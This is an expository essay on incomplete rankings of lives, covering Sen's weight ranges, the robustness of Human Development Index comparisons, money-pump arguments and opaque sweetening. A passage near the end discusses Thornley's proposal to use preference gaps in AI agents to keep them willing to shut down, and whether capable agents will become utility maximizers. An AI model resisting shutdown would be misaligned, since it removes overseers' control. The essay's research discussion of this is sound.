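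A cautious official could keep only the comparisons that hold under every reasonable reference. This would give another partial ranking without cycles. Unlike Sen's, it would follow each person's ranking of their own possible lives. But if both (1, 1) and (1, 5) were reasonable references, it would not rank person 1 at (20, 20) against person 2 at (10, 10).

Tungodden and Vallentyne propose a different repair, which compares two people only if their preferences are the same or are mirror images with the functionings exchanged. The preferences in the example are mirror images, so person 2 at (6, 26) is as well off as person 1 would be at (26, 6), which is worth 50 to person 1. Person 1 at (5, 25), which is worth 105 to her, is therefore better off than person 2. But Tungodden and Vallentyne acknowledge that few people's preferences may be related in either of these ways, and their ranking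 leaves nearly everyone else's lives unranked.

Sen's best option seems to be the shared range of weights. It keeps dominance, has no cycles, and contradicts no one whose weights lie within the range. But the more people whose values the range has to include, the fewer pairs it can rank.

### How many country comparisons survive a change of weights

The Human Development Index makes it possible to measure how much the intersection ranking ranks. The United Nations Development Programme publishes the index to compare countries on health, education and standard of living. Before 2010, it was the equally weighted average of three scores, each from 0 to 1. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2012) used 2004 data for 177 countries to examine whether each pair of countries would keep its order if the weights changed.

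They found that dominance can rank 69.7% of country pairs, which keep their order whatever the weights, even if one component gets all the weight. About 92% of pairs keep their order if each component counts for between a quarter and half of the total. The 177 countries form 15,576 pairs, so dominance leaves about 4,700 unranked and the narrower range of weights leaves about 1,200.

But among the ten highest-ranked countries, whose scores are similar, dominance ranks only 4 of the 45 pairs, and the narrower range ranks 20.

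| Weights allowed | Pairs ranked, 177 countries | Pairs ranked, top ten | Countries in the top ten that no other beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 69.7% | 4 of 45 | 6 |
| Each from 1/4 to 1/2 | about 92% | 20 of 45 | 2 |
| Equal weights only | all | 45 of 45 | 1 |

The size of a country's lead in the published index is a poor guide to whether the order will hold under different weights. Australia led Sweden by 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same amount. Australia was ahead of Sweden on all three components, so no weights could reverse their order. Ireland was well ahead of Canada on standard of living (0.995 against 0.959) but behind on health (0.882 against 0.919). Canada would draw level if health counted for about 43% of the total and the other two components shared the rest equally.

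Foster and colleagues measure the robustness of a comparison as A/(A + B), where A is the leading country's advantage at equal weights and B is the largest advantage the other country could have at any weights. If the other country can never be ahead, robustness is 100%. Iceland led the United States by 0.012 at equal weights, but the United States would lead by 0.031 if only standard of living counted, so the comparison is 0.012/0.043, or about 28%. This is just enough for Iceland to stay ahead whenever each weight is between 1/4 and 1/2. Ireland's lead over Canada is only 14% robust and can reverse within that range.

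Since 2010 the index has used a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them as the 2004 index did. Foster and colleagues explain that the same tests work on the logarithms of the scores. A country that is ahead on every component stays ahead however one stretches or compresses each scale, so dominance does not depend on the choice of scale. The figures for the narrower range do depend on it, so a share like 92% partly reflects how the index scores health and income.

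### Why the shares are so high

If the three components of the Human Development Index were unrelated and there were no ties, one country would be ahead on all three in only a quarter of pairs. With ten unrelated components, this would happen in about one pair in 500. Dominance ranks far more than a quarter of pairs on the actual index, presumably because richer countries also tend to have healthier and better-educated people.

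Using the Human Development Index and indices of economic freedom and environmental performance, Foster, McGillivray and Seth show in *Composite Indices* that how many comparisons are robust is connected to how closely the components are associated. With two components and no ties, if both rank 80% of pairs in the same order, dominance ranks exactly those 80%.

A high share of ranked pairs is therefore less impressive than it looks. If every component ranked countries in the same order, dominance would rank all of them, but any single component would give the same ranking. A partial ranking is most informative when the components measure different things and one option is still ahead on all of them, but it is also likely to rank the fewest pairs when the components differ in this way.

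The result for countries may not carry over to individual lives. An index of three national averages leaves out most of what Sen counts as a functioning, and adding more functionings can reduce the number of pairs that dominance ranks but never increase it. Choices between lives also often involve trade-offs, such as more income for less time with friends. Dominance may then rank none of the options that people seriously consider against each other.

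Averages also don't show whether the same people have several problems at once. Suppose that in each of two countries, half the people are malnourished and half are illiterate. In the first country the same people have both problems, while in the second everyone has exactly one. If having either problem makes a person poor, the first country has 50% poverty and the second has 100%. If a person must have both to count as poor, the figures are 50% and zero. Changing the definition of poverty reverses the order of the two countries, although their averages are identical.

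This issue affects the United Nations Development Programme's Multidimensional Poverty Index, which treats someone as poor when their weighted count of deprivations is high enough. Comparisons of poverty can then depend on the threshold as well as the weights. (The index also reflects how many deprivations poor people have, which would turn the reversal in this example into a tie at the lower threshold.) Yalonetzky (2012) derives the conditions under which a comparison using measures of this type holds for every choice of parameters, and illustrates them with European survey data. These conditions must concern how deprivations are spread across people, so it isn't enough for one country to be ahead on every average.

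### When a partial ranking is enough to act on

Which pairs a ranking covers matters more to someone making a choice than the share it covers. In the top ten, the range from 1/4 to 1/2 ranks fewer than half of the pairs, but Norway beats every country except Iceland, so only Norway and Iceland are maximal. This narrows the search for the country with the highest human development from ten candidates to two. But a ranking that covers 92% of all pairs is no help to someone choosing between Ireland and Canada.

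A partial ranking can therefore show which countries are far behind the rest, but it may not settle how to divide an aid budget between similar ones. Tungodden and Vallentyne note that donors increasingly use the Human Development Index to allocate aid. If a donor wants to help the worse-off of two poor countries first, and the two have close scores but different strengths, the weights that people agree on may not determine which country that is. A single published index would rank the two, but the order would depend on its particular weights.

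Narrower limits on the weights would settle more of these cases. In *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, Seth and McGillivray (2018) assume, much as Sen does, that people agree on the lowest and highest weight for each component, and they apply the resulting range to countries' improvements in the Human Development Index over time. In the 2004 data, Ireland would rank above Canada if every component counted for at least a quarter and health for no more than 40%. But anyone who thinks health should count for half, and the other two components for a quarter each, would put Canada first, and would have to be persuaded or overruled before those limits could be adopted.

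## Can an agent with an incomplete ranking be exploited?

A series of choices between unranked lives can go badly wrong, although a single such choice cannot, because neither life is better than the other. Suppose someone has A = (4, 1) and can swap it for B = (1, 2). The two are unranked, so Sen's rule permits the swap. They are then offered A− = (3.8, 1) in exchange for B. B and A− are also unranked, because their order reverses at r ≈ 0.36, so the rule permits this swap too. The person now has A−, which is worse than A at every weight, and could have kept A by refusing both offers.

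Decision theorists call a series of trades like this a money pump. The usual example is someone whose preferences run in a circle. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a new recruit who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full professorship. A dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the recruit has the original contract back and is $60 poorer. The recruit wanted each trade, whereas the person who started with A had no preference for either swap. Most of the dispute about exploiting incomplete rankings is over how much that difference matters.

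### From a possible loss to a certain one

An exploiter can't rely on the two swaps from A to A−. After the first, the agent may keep B, and the exploiter has traded B for A and gained nothing. The agent may also foresee the second offer. Gustafsson insists that a money-pump argument must allow for this, because losing to someone who knows more than you isn't a sign of irrationality. An agent with foresight predicts its last choice first and works backwards. The last choice is between A− and B, and the ranking doesn't determine which the agent will pick.

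Gustafsson argues that the agent should therefore refuse the first swap. Making both swaps is irrational, because the agent ends up with A− when it could have kept A. If a series of choices is irrational, at least one of the choices must be. It can't be the second, because A is gone by then and A− is not worse than B, so it must be the first. The rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent does later, so the first swap is irrational even if the agent then keeps B. The general requirement is that an agent not give up an option for a later choice that could leave it with a worse version of that option and could not leave it with anything better.

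Precaution protects the agent from the two swaps, but Gustafsson uses it to build a pump that works every time. Let A−− = (3.6, 1) and B− = (1, 1.9). The agent has A and knows that it will receive up to four offers, in the order A−, A−−, B, B−. Accepting one ends the series, and refusing all four means keeping A. Working backwards:

1. At the fourth offer, A and B− are unranked, so the agent might end up with either.
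2. At the third, accepting gives B, while refusing leads to A or B−. B− is worse than B, and A is not better than B, so precaution requires the agent to accept B.
3. At the second, the agent is in effect choosing between A−− now and B at the next offer. These are unranked, so it might end up with either.
4. At the first, accepting gives A−, while refusing leads to A−− or B. A−− is worse than A−, and B is not better than A−, so precaution requires the agent to accept A−.

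The agent ends up with A− although it could have kept A by refusing every offer. It can't plan to do that, because it foresees that it would accept B if it reached the third offer. But a short-sighted agent that compared each offer only with A would refuse A−.

### The premises

The argument depends on several assumptions, which in plain words are as follows:

- The gap between A and B survives a small worsening of either life.
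- The agent knows all the offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last, trusting itself to choose rationally wherever rational choices could take it.
- Knowingly paying for something one could have kept for free is irrational.
- If a series of choices is irrational, so is at least one choice in it, unless the fault lies in the agent's beliefs or preferences.
- Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent in fact does afterwards.
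- Whether a choice is rational does not depend on options that are no longer available.
- Such a series of offers is possible, and preferences that would force an agent into irrationality in any possible situation are themselves irrational.

The first premise holds for Sen's range of weights. The last rules out the defence that nobody will ever meet such an exploiter, since Gustafsson thinks that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. That seems disputable, but most critics have focused on the premise about lost options, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. He accepts that the argument would fail without it. The first swap would be safe if the agent had adopted a tie-breaking rule that favoured B over A− and it would be irrational to break that rule later.

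### Does it matter what the agent has already turned down?

Gustafsson defends the premise by arguing that A is a sunk cost. When the agent chooses between A− and B, it can no longer have A, so A's earlier availability should not affect the choice.

This only loosely resembles the sunk cost fallacy. Someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive would rather leave, so considering the sunk cost makes their evening worse. An agent that refuses A− because it gave up A keeps B, which is not worse than A−. It uses the past to choose between two options that it doesn't rank against each other.

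The philosopher Elliott Thornley turns this into a rule against choosing any option that is worse than one already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has swapped A for B will keep B. The rule also protects the agent from being exploited by the four offers. If the agent refuses B at the third offer, it won't take B− at the fourth, so it is certain to end up with A. If it refuses A− at the first offer, it won't take A−− later, so it ends up with A or B. Neither is worse than A−, and A is better, so even an agent acting out of precaution now has reason to refuse the first offer.

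Thornley also argues that the rule never makes an agent with foresight act against its own ranking. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between P and Q. The rule would make it act against its ranking only if it excluded P for being worse than X while Q was worse than P. But then, by transitivity, both options would be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken X.

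*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a LessWrong post, objects that Gustafsson seems to assume that agents have no memory. The objection isn't quite right, because an agent may remember A and still think it irrelevant. But an agent that remembers A needs a reason to ignore that information when using it has no downside and prevents a loss.

Planning is much easier for an agent that ignores the past. It can solve a long problem by settling the last choices first and treating them as fixed while it considers earlier ones, a method known as dynamic programming. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, notes that this method is no longer valid if the right choice at the end depends on how the agent got there. The paper nevertheless proposes ways of planning that avoid money pumps and remain practical to compute, by treating the decision maker's successive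 selves as cooperating on a plan. Its subject is departures from expected utility in general, not unranked lives, but in both cases taking the past into account makes planning harder to compute without making the resulting choices irrational.

Broome's version of Sartre's student raises a different difficulty. The student stays with his mother on the first day and considers leaving by a more dangerous route on the second. Under Thornley's rule he may not go, because he has turned down a safer route. Another student, who arrives on the second day and never had the safer route, may go. It is strange that the first student has to stay when both now face the same options and rank them in the same way.

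If the first student knew on the first day what would happen on the second day, the verdict is easier to accept, because he could have chosen between staying and the safe route, and leaving late was never a sensible plan. If he didn't know, his loss may be due to ignorance, and the case for holding him to the rule is weak. The rule is more convincing as a way to carry out a plan than as a permanent restriction on anyone who has ever refused something.

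### Refusing every trade that isn't an improvement

John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, once defended a simpler policy, under which an agent trades only for something strictly better than what it has. This resembles Bewley's rule, which also favours the status quo. An agent with A will refuse B and so never reach A−. The agent will also refuse all four of Gustafsson's offers.

The policy fails when the series ends in an improvement. Suppose the agent can swap A for B, and then B for A+ = (4.1, 1). It refuses B because B isn't better than A, so it ends with A when it could have had A+. Even if it had B, it would refuse A+, because B and A+ are also unranked.

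Thornley's rule about refused options doesn't handle this case by itself, since the agent that keeps A has not yet refused A+. Under his fuller rule, the agent also looks ahead before each choice. It rules out any series of trades if another available series leads to something better, and picks freely among the rest. This rules out keeping A, because the agent could get A+ instead. The agent swaps A for B, and may then take A+ or keep B.

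Gustafsson describes another decision tree, in which precaution doesn't protect the agent. The agent starts with A and may swap it for B. If it does, it can then swap B for A−, and if it doesn't, it can swap A for B−. Both branches contain a possible loss, so precaution gives no reason to choose one over the other.

The table lists the lives that an agent starting with A might end up with. A− and B− are always losses, and A is a loss in the second series.

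| Rule | Offered B, then A− | Offered B, then A+ | A possible loss on each branch | Four offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sen's rule, one choice at a time | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ | A, B, A− or B− | A, B or B− |
| Precaution | A | B or A+ | A, B, A− or B− | A− |
| Only trade for something better | A | A | A | A |
| Thornley's fuller rule | A or B | B or A+ | A or B | A or B |

Only the last rule avoids every loss, and it still leaves the agent free to choose between A (or A+) and B. It amounts to applying Sen's rule to whole plans instead of single choices. The agent picks a plan that no available plan beats and keeps to it.

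Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves general results for a rule of this type. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and excludes any that another plan beat earlier. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit that.

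The first is easy to achieve when there is no uncertainty. The ranking only has to meet Suzumura's condition, which forbids cycles containing a "better than", and the agent need not look ahead. Gustafsson's four offers force a loss only on an agent that takes precautions. Opportunism requires the extra restriction on plans. With that restriction, an agent that knows the decision tree always ends with an option that was maximal at the start, whether it plans forwards or reasons backwards.

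The results extend to uncertain outcomes. Planning forwards is safe as long as the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent intends to do after it, and reasoning backwards is safe even when it does. Petersen's method for reasoning backwards deals with gaps in the ranking by splitting the problem. If the agent can't predict whether it will later pick A− or B, it solves the problem once on each assumption and keeps the better solution. Petersen shows that the agent also needs the restriction on plans, because without it the agent may still miss a sure gain.

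### The agreement argument

All of this assumes the agent knows which offers to expect, or at least how likely they are. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) give up Wentworth's earlier view and argue that an agent with gaps in its ranking has a reason to fill them before the offers arrive.

They picture the agent as a committee whose members can each veto any trade. In their example, David and John share a pizza. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least. Of the other toppings, David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom, while John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. Both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom, but if they can only get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, John vetoes the trade to anchovy and David vetoes the trade from anchovy to pepperoni. So they agree in advance to drop both vetoes, which gives the committee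 a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

The same thing can happen with Sen's weights. Suppose one member values lives at r = 1/5 and so ranks B above both A and A+, while the other values them at r = 1/2 and ranks B below both. The agent is equally likely to start with A and be offered B, or to start with B and be offered A+. If both members can veto trades, the agent keeps what it has, so it has an even chance of A or B. Without the vetoes, it has an even chance of B or A+, so B is as likely as before and A+ replaces A. Removing the vetoes therefore raises the expected value from 2 to 2.01 for the first member and from 2.75 to 2.775 for the second.

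If the agent were three times as likely to start with B as with A, dropping both vetoes would hurt the first member, because A+ would replace B too often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the agreement. The second member gives up the veto for certain, but the first gives it up only with probability 1/3. The chance of B then stays at 3/4, and the remaining 1/4 moves from A to A+. They argue that such an agreement exists whenever one option is better than another and a third is unranked with both. Once no such trio is left, a utility function can represent the ranking, so they conclude that avoiding dominated strategies implies maximizing utility.

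Wentworth and Lorell list several weak points in their argument. The members ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the agreement. A trade's value may depend on what it makes possible later, and may change as time runs out or information arrives. Members who expect different offers may not find terms that suit both. Wentworth and Lorell think more flexible agreements could deal with most of these problems, and that the inconsistent foresight is realistic when a designer or training process shapes an agent that will not itself look ahead. Agreements also take effort to negotiate, and people with private information often fail to reach a deal that would benefit everyone. These difficulties matter more for a real committee than for one person with several weights in mind.

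Thornley replies that the argument works only against agents that veto every trade that isn't an improvement. An agent that foresees that B leads to A+ will take B without any agreement. An agent that doesn't foresee this won't know that it has missed A+, so the loss gives it no reason to change its ranking. Filling a gap in the ranking also doesn't always help a short-sighted agent. Suppose that choosing B over A would lead to an offer of A+ half the time, and choosing A over B would lead to an offer of B+ the other half. The agent misses an improvement half the time whatever its chance of picking A, so a fixed preference between A and B does no better than choosing at random.

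### How much of the gap survives good planning

This reply is convincing for the simple series of swaps, but it doesn't fully answer the example with uncertain starting points. In that example, a planning agent can avoid the loss by comparing whole policies before it knows where it will start. Accepting both offers is better than refusing both. Leaving randomization aside, three policies remain: accept both, accept only B in place of A, or accept only A+ in place of B. Each is what a maximizer with a single weight would do. Accepting only B is best when r is below about 0.323, accepting both is best when r is between about 0.323 and 1/3, and accepting only A+ is best when r is above 1/3.

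Tossing a coin at each offer, however, gives expected values of 2.005 and 2.7625, and at every weight this is lower than the expected value of accepting both. *Choosing how to choose* (2025) proves a more general result of this kind for agents with a range of probabilities instead of a range of weights. If the agent has precise views about which decisions it is likely to face, then under some further conditions, a policy of picking at random among maximal options is not itself maximal. The paper concludes that the agent should coordinate how it resolves its gaps.

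Sen's remark that either option will do holds for a choice made once and for a choice among unbeaten policies. But someone who applies it separately at each step can do worse, by their own standards, than they had to.

A coordinated agent looks a lot like one with a complete ranking, but Petersen denies that this makes its ranking complete. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay, and anyone watching can then predict where it will end up. The mule still needn't prefer hay, because it could just as well have set off towards the water. A reader's comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the agent only "frontloads" the completion, since its initial choice of plan fixes everything that follows.

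Both descriptions seem accurate. The agent's ranking permits several plans, so it does not determine the agent's behaviour in advance. But an observer who sees only what the agent does after choosing a plan may be unable to distinguish it from a maximizer. If the agent needs to keep treating A and B as open, a gap that exists only before the plan begins is not enough.

The same issue arises when the agent faces decisions it could not foresee. If it once gave up A+ for B, Thornley's rule forbids it from ever taking A, since A is worse than A+. From then on it will always choose B over A, so in practice the gap in its ranking has closed. Past refusals can even lead the rule to forbid every available option. Suppose the agent takes B over A+ one day, takes A+ over B+ = (1, 2.1) the next, and then unexpectedly has to choose between A and B. The rule forbids both, because A is worse than A+ and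 B is worse than B+, and the agent has turned down both A+ and B+.

Petersen's results limit how far completion can go under his own rule. For agents that are unaware of what options may come up, in decision trees without chance events, completion occurs only if new options appear. Even then, the number of options that are unranked with one another permanently limits the amount of completion, and some sets of options always keep gaps in their ranking.

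### What reason requires and what capable agents will do

Gustafsson concludes that it is irrational to have gaps in one's preferences. The argument shows that an agent that has gaps, plans ahead, takes precautions and ignores the options it has turned down is open to a sure loss. Sen can accept this and have the agent take those options into account, at least while it carries out a plan. This makes the agent's decision rule less simple, but never requires it to choose a worse life over a better one.

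Gustafsson relies on completeness to argue for transitivity. If the argument for completeness fails, an agent with an incomplete ranking can also resist the argument for transitivity.

Recent work on small improvements also supports the view that an incomplete ranking need not be irrational. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) find that the small-improvement argument is one of three related arguments, none of which need threaten the possibility of rational choice. They suggest that the threat arises only if the underlying ranking is complete. If A+ is slightly better than A, ranking both as equal to B would violate transitivity, but leaving both unranked against B would not.

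The other conclusion is a prediction that sufficiently capable agents will come to maximize expected utility. Writers on AI safety have often made this prediction on the grounds that theorems show any other agent will pursue dominated strategies. Thornley, who wants to use gaps in AI agents' rankings to keep them willing to shut down, went through the theorems usually cited and found none that establishes this. Neither the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem nor Leonard Savage's version, which also derives the agent's probabilities, mentions losses. Arguments about sure losses from bets constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes a complete and transitive ranking.

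Without such a theorem, the prediction depends on how agents come about and what they encounter. Wentworth and Lorell's argument gives some support to it when a designer or a training process penalizes missed gains in an agent that can't foresee its offers. An agent that plans well is under less pressure to fill its gaps, since it already avoids the losses. But it can still lose them, because its ranking may give it little reason to protect them. If someone gave it a preference for A over B, it would choose A, which it never ranked below B. Thornley regards this indifference to losing gaps as a serious limitation of his proposal.

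## Does an incomplete ranking give bad advice under risk?

Planning ahead can protect an agent from a series of bad trades, but it doesn't help with a single choice whose result depends on chance. One lottery may seem clearly better than another beforehand, even though the agent won't be able to rank their results, whatever happens.

Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the life A = (4, 1) and which holds B = (1, 2). Someone then adds a small bonus to one box, which turns A into A+ = (4.1, 1) or B into B+ = (1, 2.1). A person must choose a box, knowing which one has the bonus but not how the coin landed.

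| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | A | B |
| Bonus box | B+ | A+ |

If the coin landed heads, the choice is between A and B+; if tails, between B and A+. Both pairs are unranked, so the life in the bonus box is not better than the other in either case. Yet both boxes offer the same chances of A and B, and only one adds a bonus. This puzzle, called opaque sweetening, comes from *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010).

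### Two ways to reason about the boxes

In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Harvey Lederman sets out Hare's arguments for both answers. The argument for the bonus box uses a third box that holds A+ on heads and B+ on tails. This box is better than the plain one however the coin lands. It also offers the same chances of the same lives as the bonus box, so those two should be equally good. The bonus box must therefore be better than the plain one.

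The opposing argument uses a principle that Hare calls Recognition, under which a person may take either of two options if they would have no preference between the outcomes however the chance event turned out. Someone choosing between the boxes knows that they would have no preference once they learned how the coin had landed, so they may take the plain box.

Hare cautiously sides with the first argument. His view, prospectism, compares options only by the probabilities they give to each outcome. Miriam Schoenfield, Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield accept a principle like Recognition. They and Ryan Doody have defended a rival view, deferentialism, which lets an agent use different weights in different states. With r = 1/2 on heads, A scores 3 and B+ scores 2.6. With r = 1/5 on tails, B scores 2.2 and A+ scores 1.82, so a deferentialist may choose the plain box.

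An agent with a multi-utility representation takes the bonus box, because each utility function applies the same weight in both states. The bonus box has an expected value of 2.06 at r = 1/5 and 2.825 at r = 1/2, compared with 2 and 2.75 for the plain box. At r = 0.3, choosing the bonus box gains 0.2 on heads and loses 0.07 on tails. At r = 0.4, it loses 0.1 on heads and gains 0.24 on tails. Which box is better in each state depends on the weight, but the bonus box has the higher expected value at every weight.

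Schoenfield objects that this requires people to make choices they are certain will bring no improvement in value, which she calls an "expected-value fetish". Ralf Bader replies in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) that the case for the bonus requires only stochastic dominance, not expected values. Roughly, one lottery stochastically dominates another if we can pair equal chances in the two so that the first lottery's outcome is at least as good in every pair and better in some. Here, the half chance of A+ pairs with the half chance of A, and the half chance of B+ pairs with the half chance of B.

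Doody presses a harder case. In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (Doody 2019), he defends prospectism against the charge that it violates a dominance principle, but then argues that it faces a worse problem. Lederman describes a principle that Doody thinks defenders of incompleteness must reject. It permits a person to pass up an option that is better in no state and worse in states with a total probability above one half. A draw with five equally likely tickets shows how Sen's weights conflict with it:

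| Ticket | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | (4.1, 1) | (4.2, 1) | (4.3, 1) | (4.5, 1) | (1, 2.1) |
| Option Y | (4.2, 1) | (4.3, 1) | (4.4, 1) | (1, 2) | (4, 1) |

X is worse than Y on the first three tickets and unranked with it on the other two. But X has the higher expected value at every weight, by 1.944 to 1.916 at r = 1/5 and by 3.03 to 2.99 at r = 1/2. Choosing X seems strange if one compares the options ticket by ticket, but less strange if one ignores the ticket numbers, because one can then pair each of X's lives with one of Y's that is no better. *Hard Choices Made Harder*, also by Doody, proves that no decision theory for people with incomplete rankings can satisfy all of a set of plausible constraints, so every such theory violates at least one of them.

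But Recognition has a more serious problem. Lederman shows that it conflicts with an ordinary way of valuing gambles that vary in only one respect. In the running example, suppose one coin toss gives (1, 5) on heads and (9, 5) on tails, while another gives (5, 4) on heads and (5, 6.2) on tails. Someone who is neutral about risk, and for whom each extra unit of a functioning matters equally, should treat the first toss as worth (5, 5) and the second as worth (5, 5.1), which is better. But the two results are unranked on both heads and tails, so Recognition permits choosing the first toss.

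Deferentialism has even odder results. Lederman calculates that it permits a person who loves matchsticks to refuse an even chance of winning a hundred matchsticks or losing one. Sen's narrower range of weights makes such refusals less extreme but still allows some. A deferentialist may refuse an even chance of gaining two units of nourishment or losing one, by valuing the gain at r = 1/5 (2 × 1/5 = 0.4) and the loss at r = 1/2 (1 × 1/2 = 0.5). Only nourishment is at stake, so a dispute about how it compares with public life should make no difference. Someone who uses Sen's weights therefore has good reason to take the bonus.

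### A lottery that beats D although neither of its outcomes does

The bonus box might at least yield something better than the plain box might have, since A+ is better than A. But a coin toss between A and B is better than the certainty of D = (2, 1.55), even though neither A nor B is better than D. At r = 1/5, the toss has an expected value of 2 and D is worth 1.95. At r = 1/2, the values are 2.75 and 2.55. The toss is also worth more than D at every weight in between, whereas A and B are each worth less than D at some weights.

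This violates negative dominance (Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*), the principle that if one lottery is better than another, some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. When the ranking is complete, no plausible theory violates this principle, because it then requires only that one lottery can't be better than another if its best outcome is no better than the other's worst.

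Lederman gives two reasons to keep the principle when the ranking has gaps. First, a preference needs an explanation. If someone doesn't care about coin tosses for their own sake, and doesn't prefer A or B to D, it is hard to see why they should prefer a toss between A and B to D. Second, Sen's rule permits a person to choose D from {A, B, D}, but may no longer permit it if a coin toss between A and B replaces those two options. Yet the toss can only lead to lives that the person was free to pass up.

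The conflict arises because A and B are both unranked with D, but the life halfway between them, (2.5, 1.5), is better than D. A theory could avoid the conflict by requiring that anything between two lives unranked with D is also unranked with D. Lederman thinks this requirement is too restrictive. If a person can be unable to rank a gain in nourishment against a loss in public life, they can presumably also be unable to rank the reverse exchange. The life halfway between the two results will often be better than the life the person started with.

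### Why the conflict reaches independence

One might respond that a lottery between A and B isn't worth the life halfway between them. Lederman's main result derives the conflict without assuming that it is. He proves that no transitive ranking of lotteries over all pairs of scores can meet the following conditions together:

- Some pairs of lives are unranked. In the version closest to Sen's, one life is at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high at two given weights, which here are 1/5 and 1/2.
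- A lottery whose outcomes differ in only one functioning is exactly as good as its average outcome.
- The ranking satisfies independence.
- The ranking satisfies negative dominance.

His example is Mira, who has five matchsticks and five marbles and values each kind linearly. She can't rank what she has against gaining four of one kind and losing two of the other. The argument goes as follows:

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks is exactly as good as what she has. So is the same gamble with marbles.
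2. By independence, a coin toss to decide which gamble she plays is also exactly as good as what she has. She then has a 1/4 chance of each of four results.
3. Improve two of these results. If she loses four matchsticks, she now gets four marbles, and if she loses four marbles, she gets four matchsticks. The new gamble is better than what she has.
4. Two of the results now include a gain of four marbles, with a loss of either four matchsticks or none. On average, she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. The other two results average out to a gain of four matchsticks and a loss of two marbles. By independence, the gamble is exactly as good as an even chance of these two averages.

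So Mira should prefer a coin toss to what she has, although she prefers neither of its results.

These steps lead to two unranked results only if the largest reasonable weight is more than four times the smallest. In Sen's example it is only 2.5 times the smallest, but the same conditions still make the toss between A and B better than D. Averaging one functioning at a time shows that a half-and-half mixture of the toss and the life (4, 0.25) is as good as a half-and-half mixture of D and the life (4.5, 0.2). Since (4.5, 0.2) is better than (4, 0.25) at every weight, by independence the toss is better than D.

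Risk aversion doesn't remove the conflict. Lederman proves a version in which a gamble on one functioning need only be exactly as good as some certain outcome between its best and its worst. This version also assumes that any outcome between a better and a worse one is exactly as good as some mixture of the two. These assumptions allow for risk aversion and for each extra unit mattering less than the one before. For example, if an agent values each life at the square root of its score, the toss between A and B still beats D, by 1.412 to 1.396 at r = 1/5 and by 1.657 to 1.597 at r = 1/2.

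Lederman shows that a multi-utility representation is compatible with negative dominance if its set contains every utility function that respects dominance. But some of those functions jump from 0 to 1 at the agent's present life and stay at 1 for anything better. The agent then couldn't rank a gamble with a 99% chance of a far better life and a 1% chance of a slightly worse one above its present life. Few people who accept Sen's weights would want to leave so much unranked.

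### An argument with two people

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use negative dominance to argue against incompleteness itself. Their argument doesn't assume independence or say how to average functionings. It concerns a choice that affects two people:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann gets A, Ben gets B | Ann gets B, Ben gets A |
| Lottery 2 | Ann gets A+, Ben gets A | Ann gets B, Ben gets B |

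Ben has an even chance of life A or life B in both lotteries. Ann has the same chances in Lottery 1, but Lottery 2 improves her A to A+. So Lottery 2 seems better. But if A and B are unranked, an outcome where one person gets A and the other gets B seems to be unranked against an outcome where both get the same life. A slight improvement for Ann doesn't change this, so neither outcome of Lottery 2 is better than either outcome of Lottery 1.

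Adding the two people's values using Sen's weights supports both halves of the argument. Either outcome of Lottery 1 has a total value of 5r + 3. The outcomes of Lottery 2 total 8.1r + 2 and 2r + 4, and each is more than 5r + 3 at some weights and less at others. But the expected total of Lottery 2 is 5.05r + 3, which is higher than Lottery 1's at every weight.

Tarsney and colleagues state their assumptions as follows:

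- Personal Good: if everyone has the same chance of existing in two lotteries, and one of them gives nobody worse prospects and somebody better ones, it is better overall. Stochastic dominance determines whether a person's prospects are better.
- Incomparability Transmission: if two outcomes differ only in which of two lives one person has, and those lives are unranked, then so are the outcomes.
- Small Improvements: if an outcome is unranked with two others, one can slightly improve or worsen somebody's life in it without closing either gap.
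- Richness: the outcomes and lotteries that the argument needs are available to compare.
- Negative Dominance: a lottery is not better than another if none of its outcomes is at least as good as any outcome of the other.

(The last condition is slightly weaker than Lederman's version, because it doesn't apply if the two lotteries have equally good outcomes.) Together, the five assumptions imply that every pair of lives is ranked.

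The paper extends the result to gaps that don't come from comparing individual lives. Suppose people can rank every pair of lives but can't rank an equal distribution against a richer, less equal one. If that gap persists whatever happens to everyone else, the same argument works with two groups in place of Ann and Ben. The paper also argues that if all outcomes are ranked, so are all lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities. The proof replaces the people in each state with new people in an equally good outcome, then moves everyone into a single state, which reduces any comparison of these lotteries to a comparison of two outcomes.

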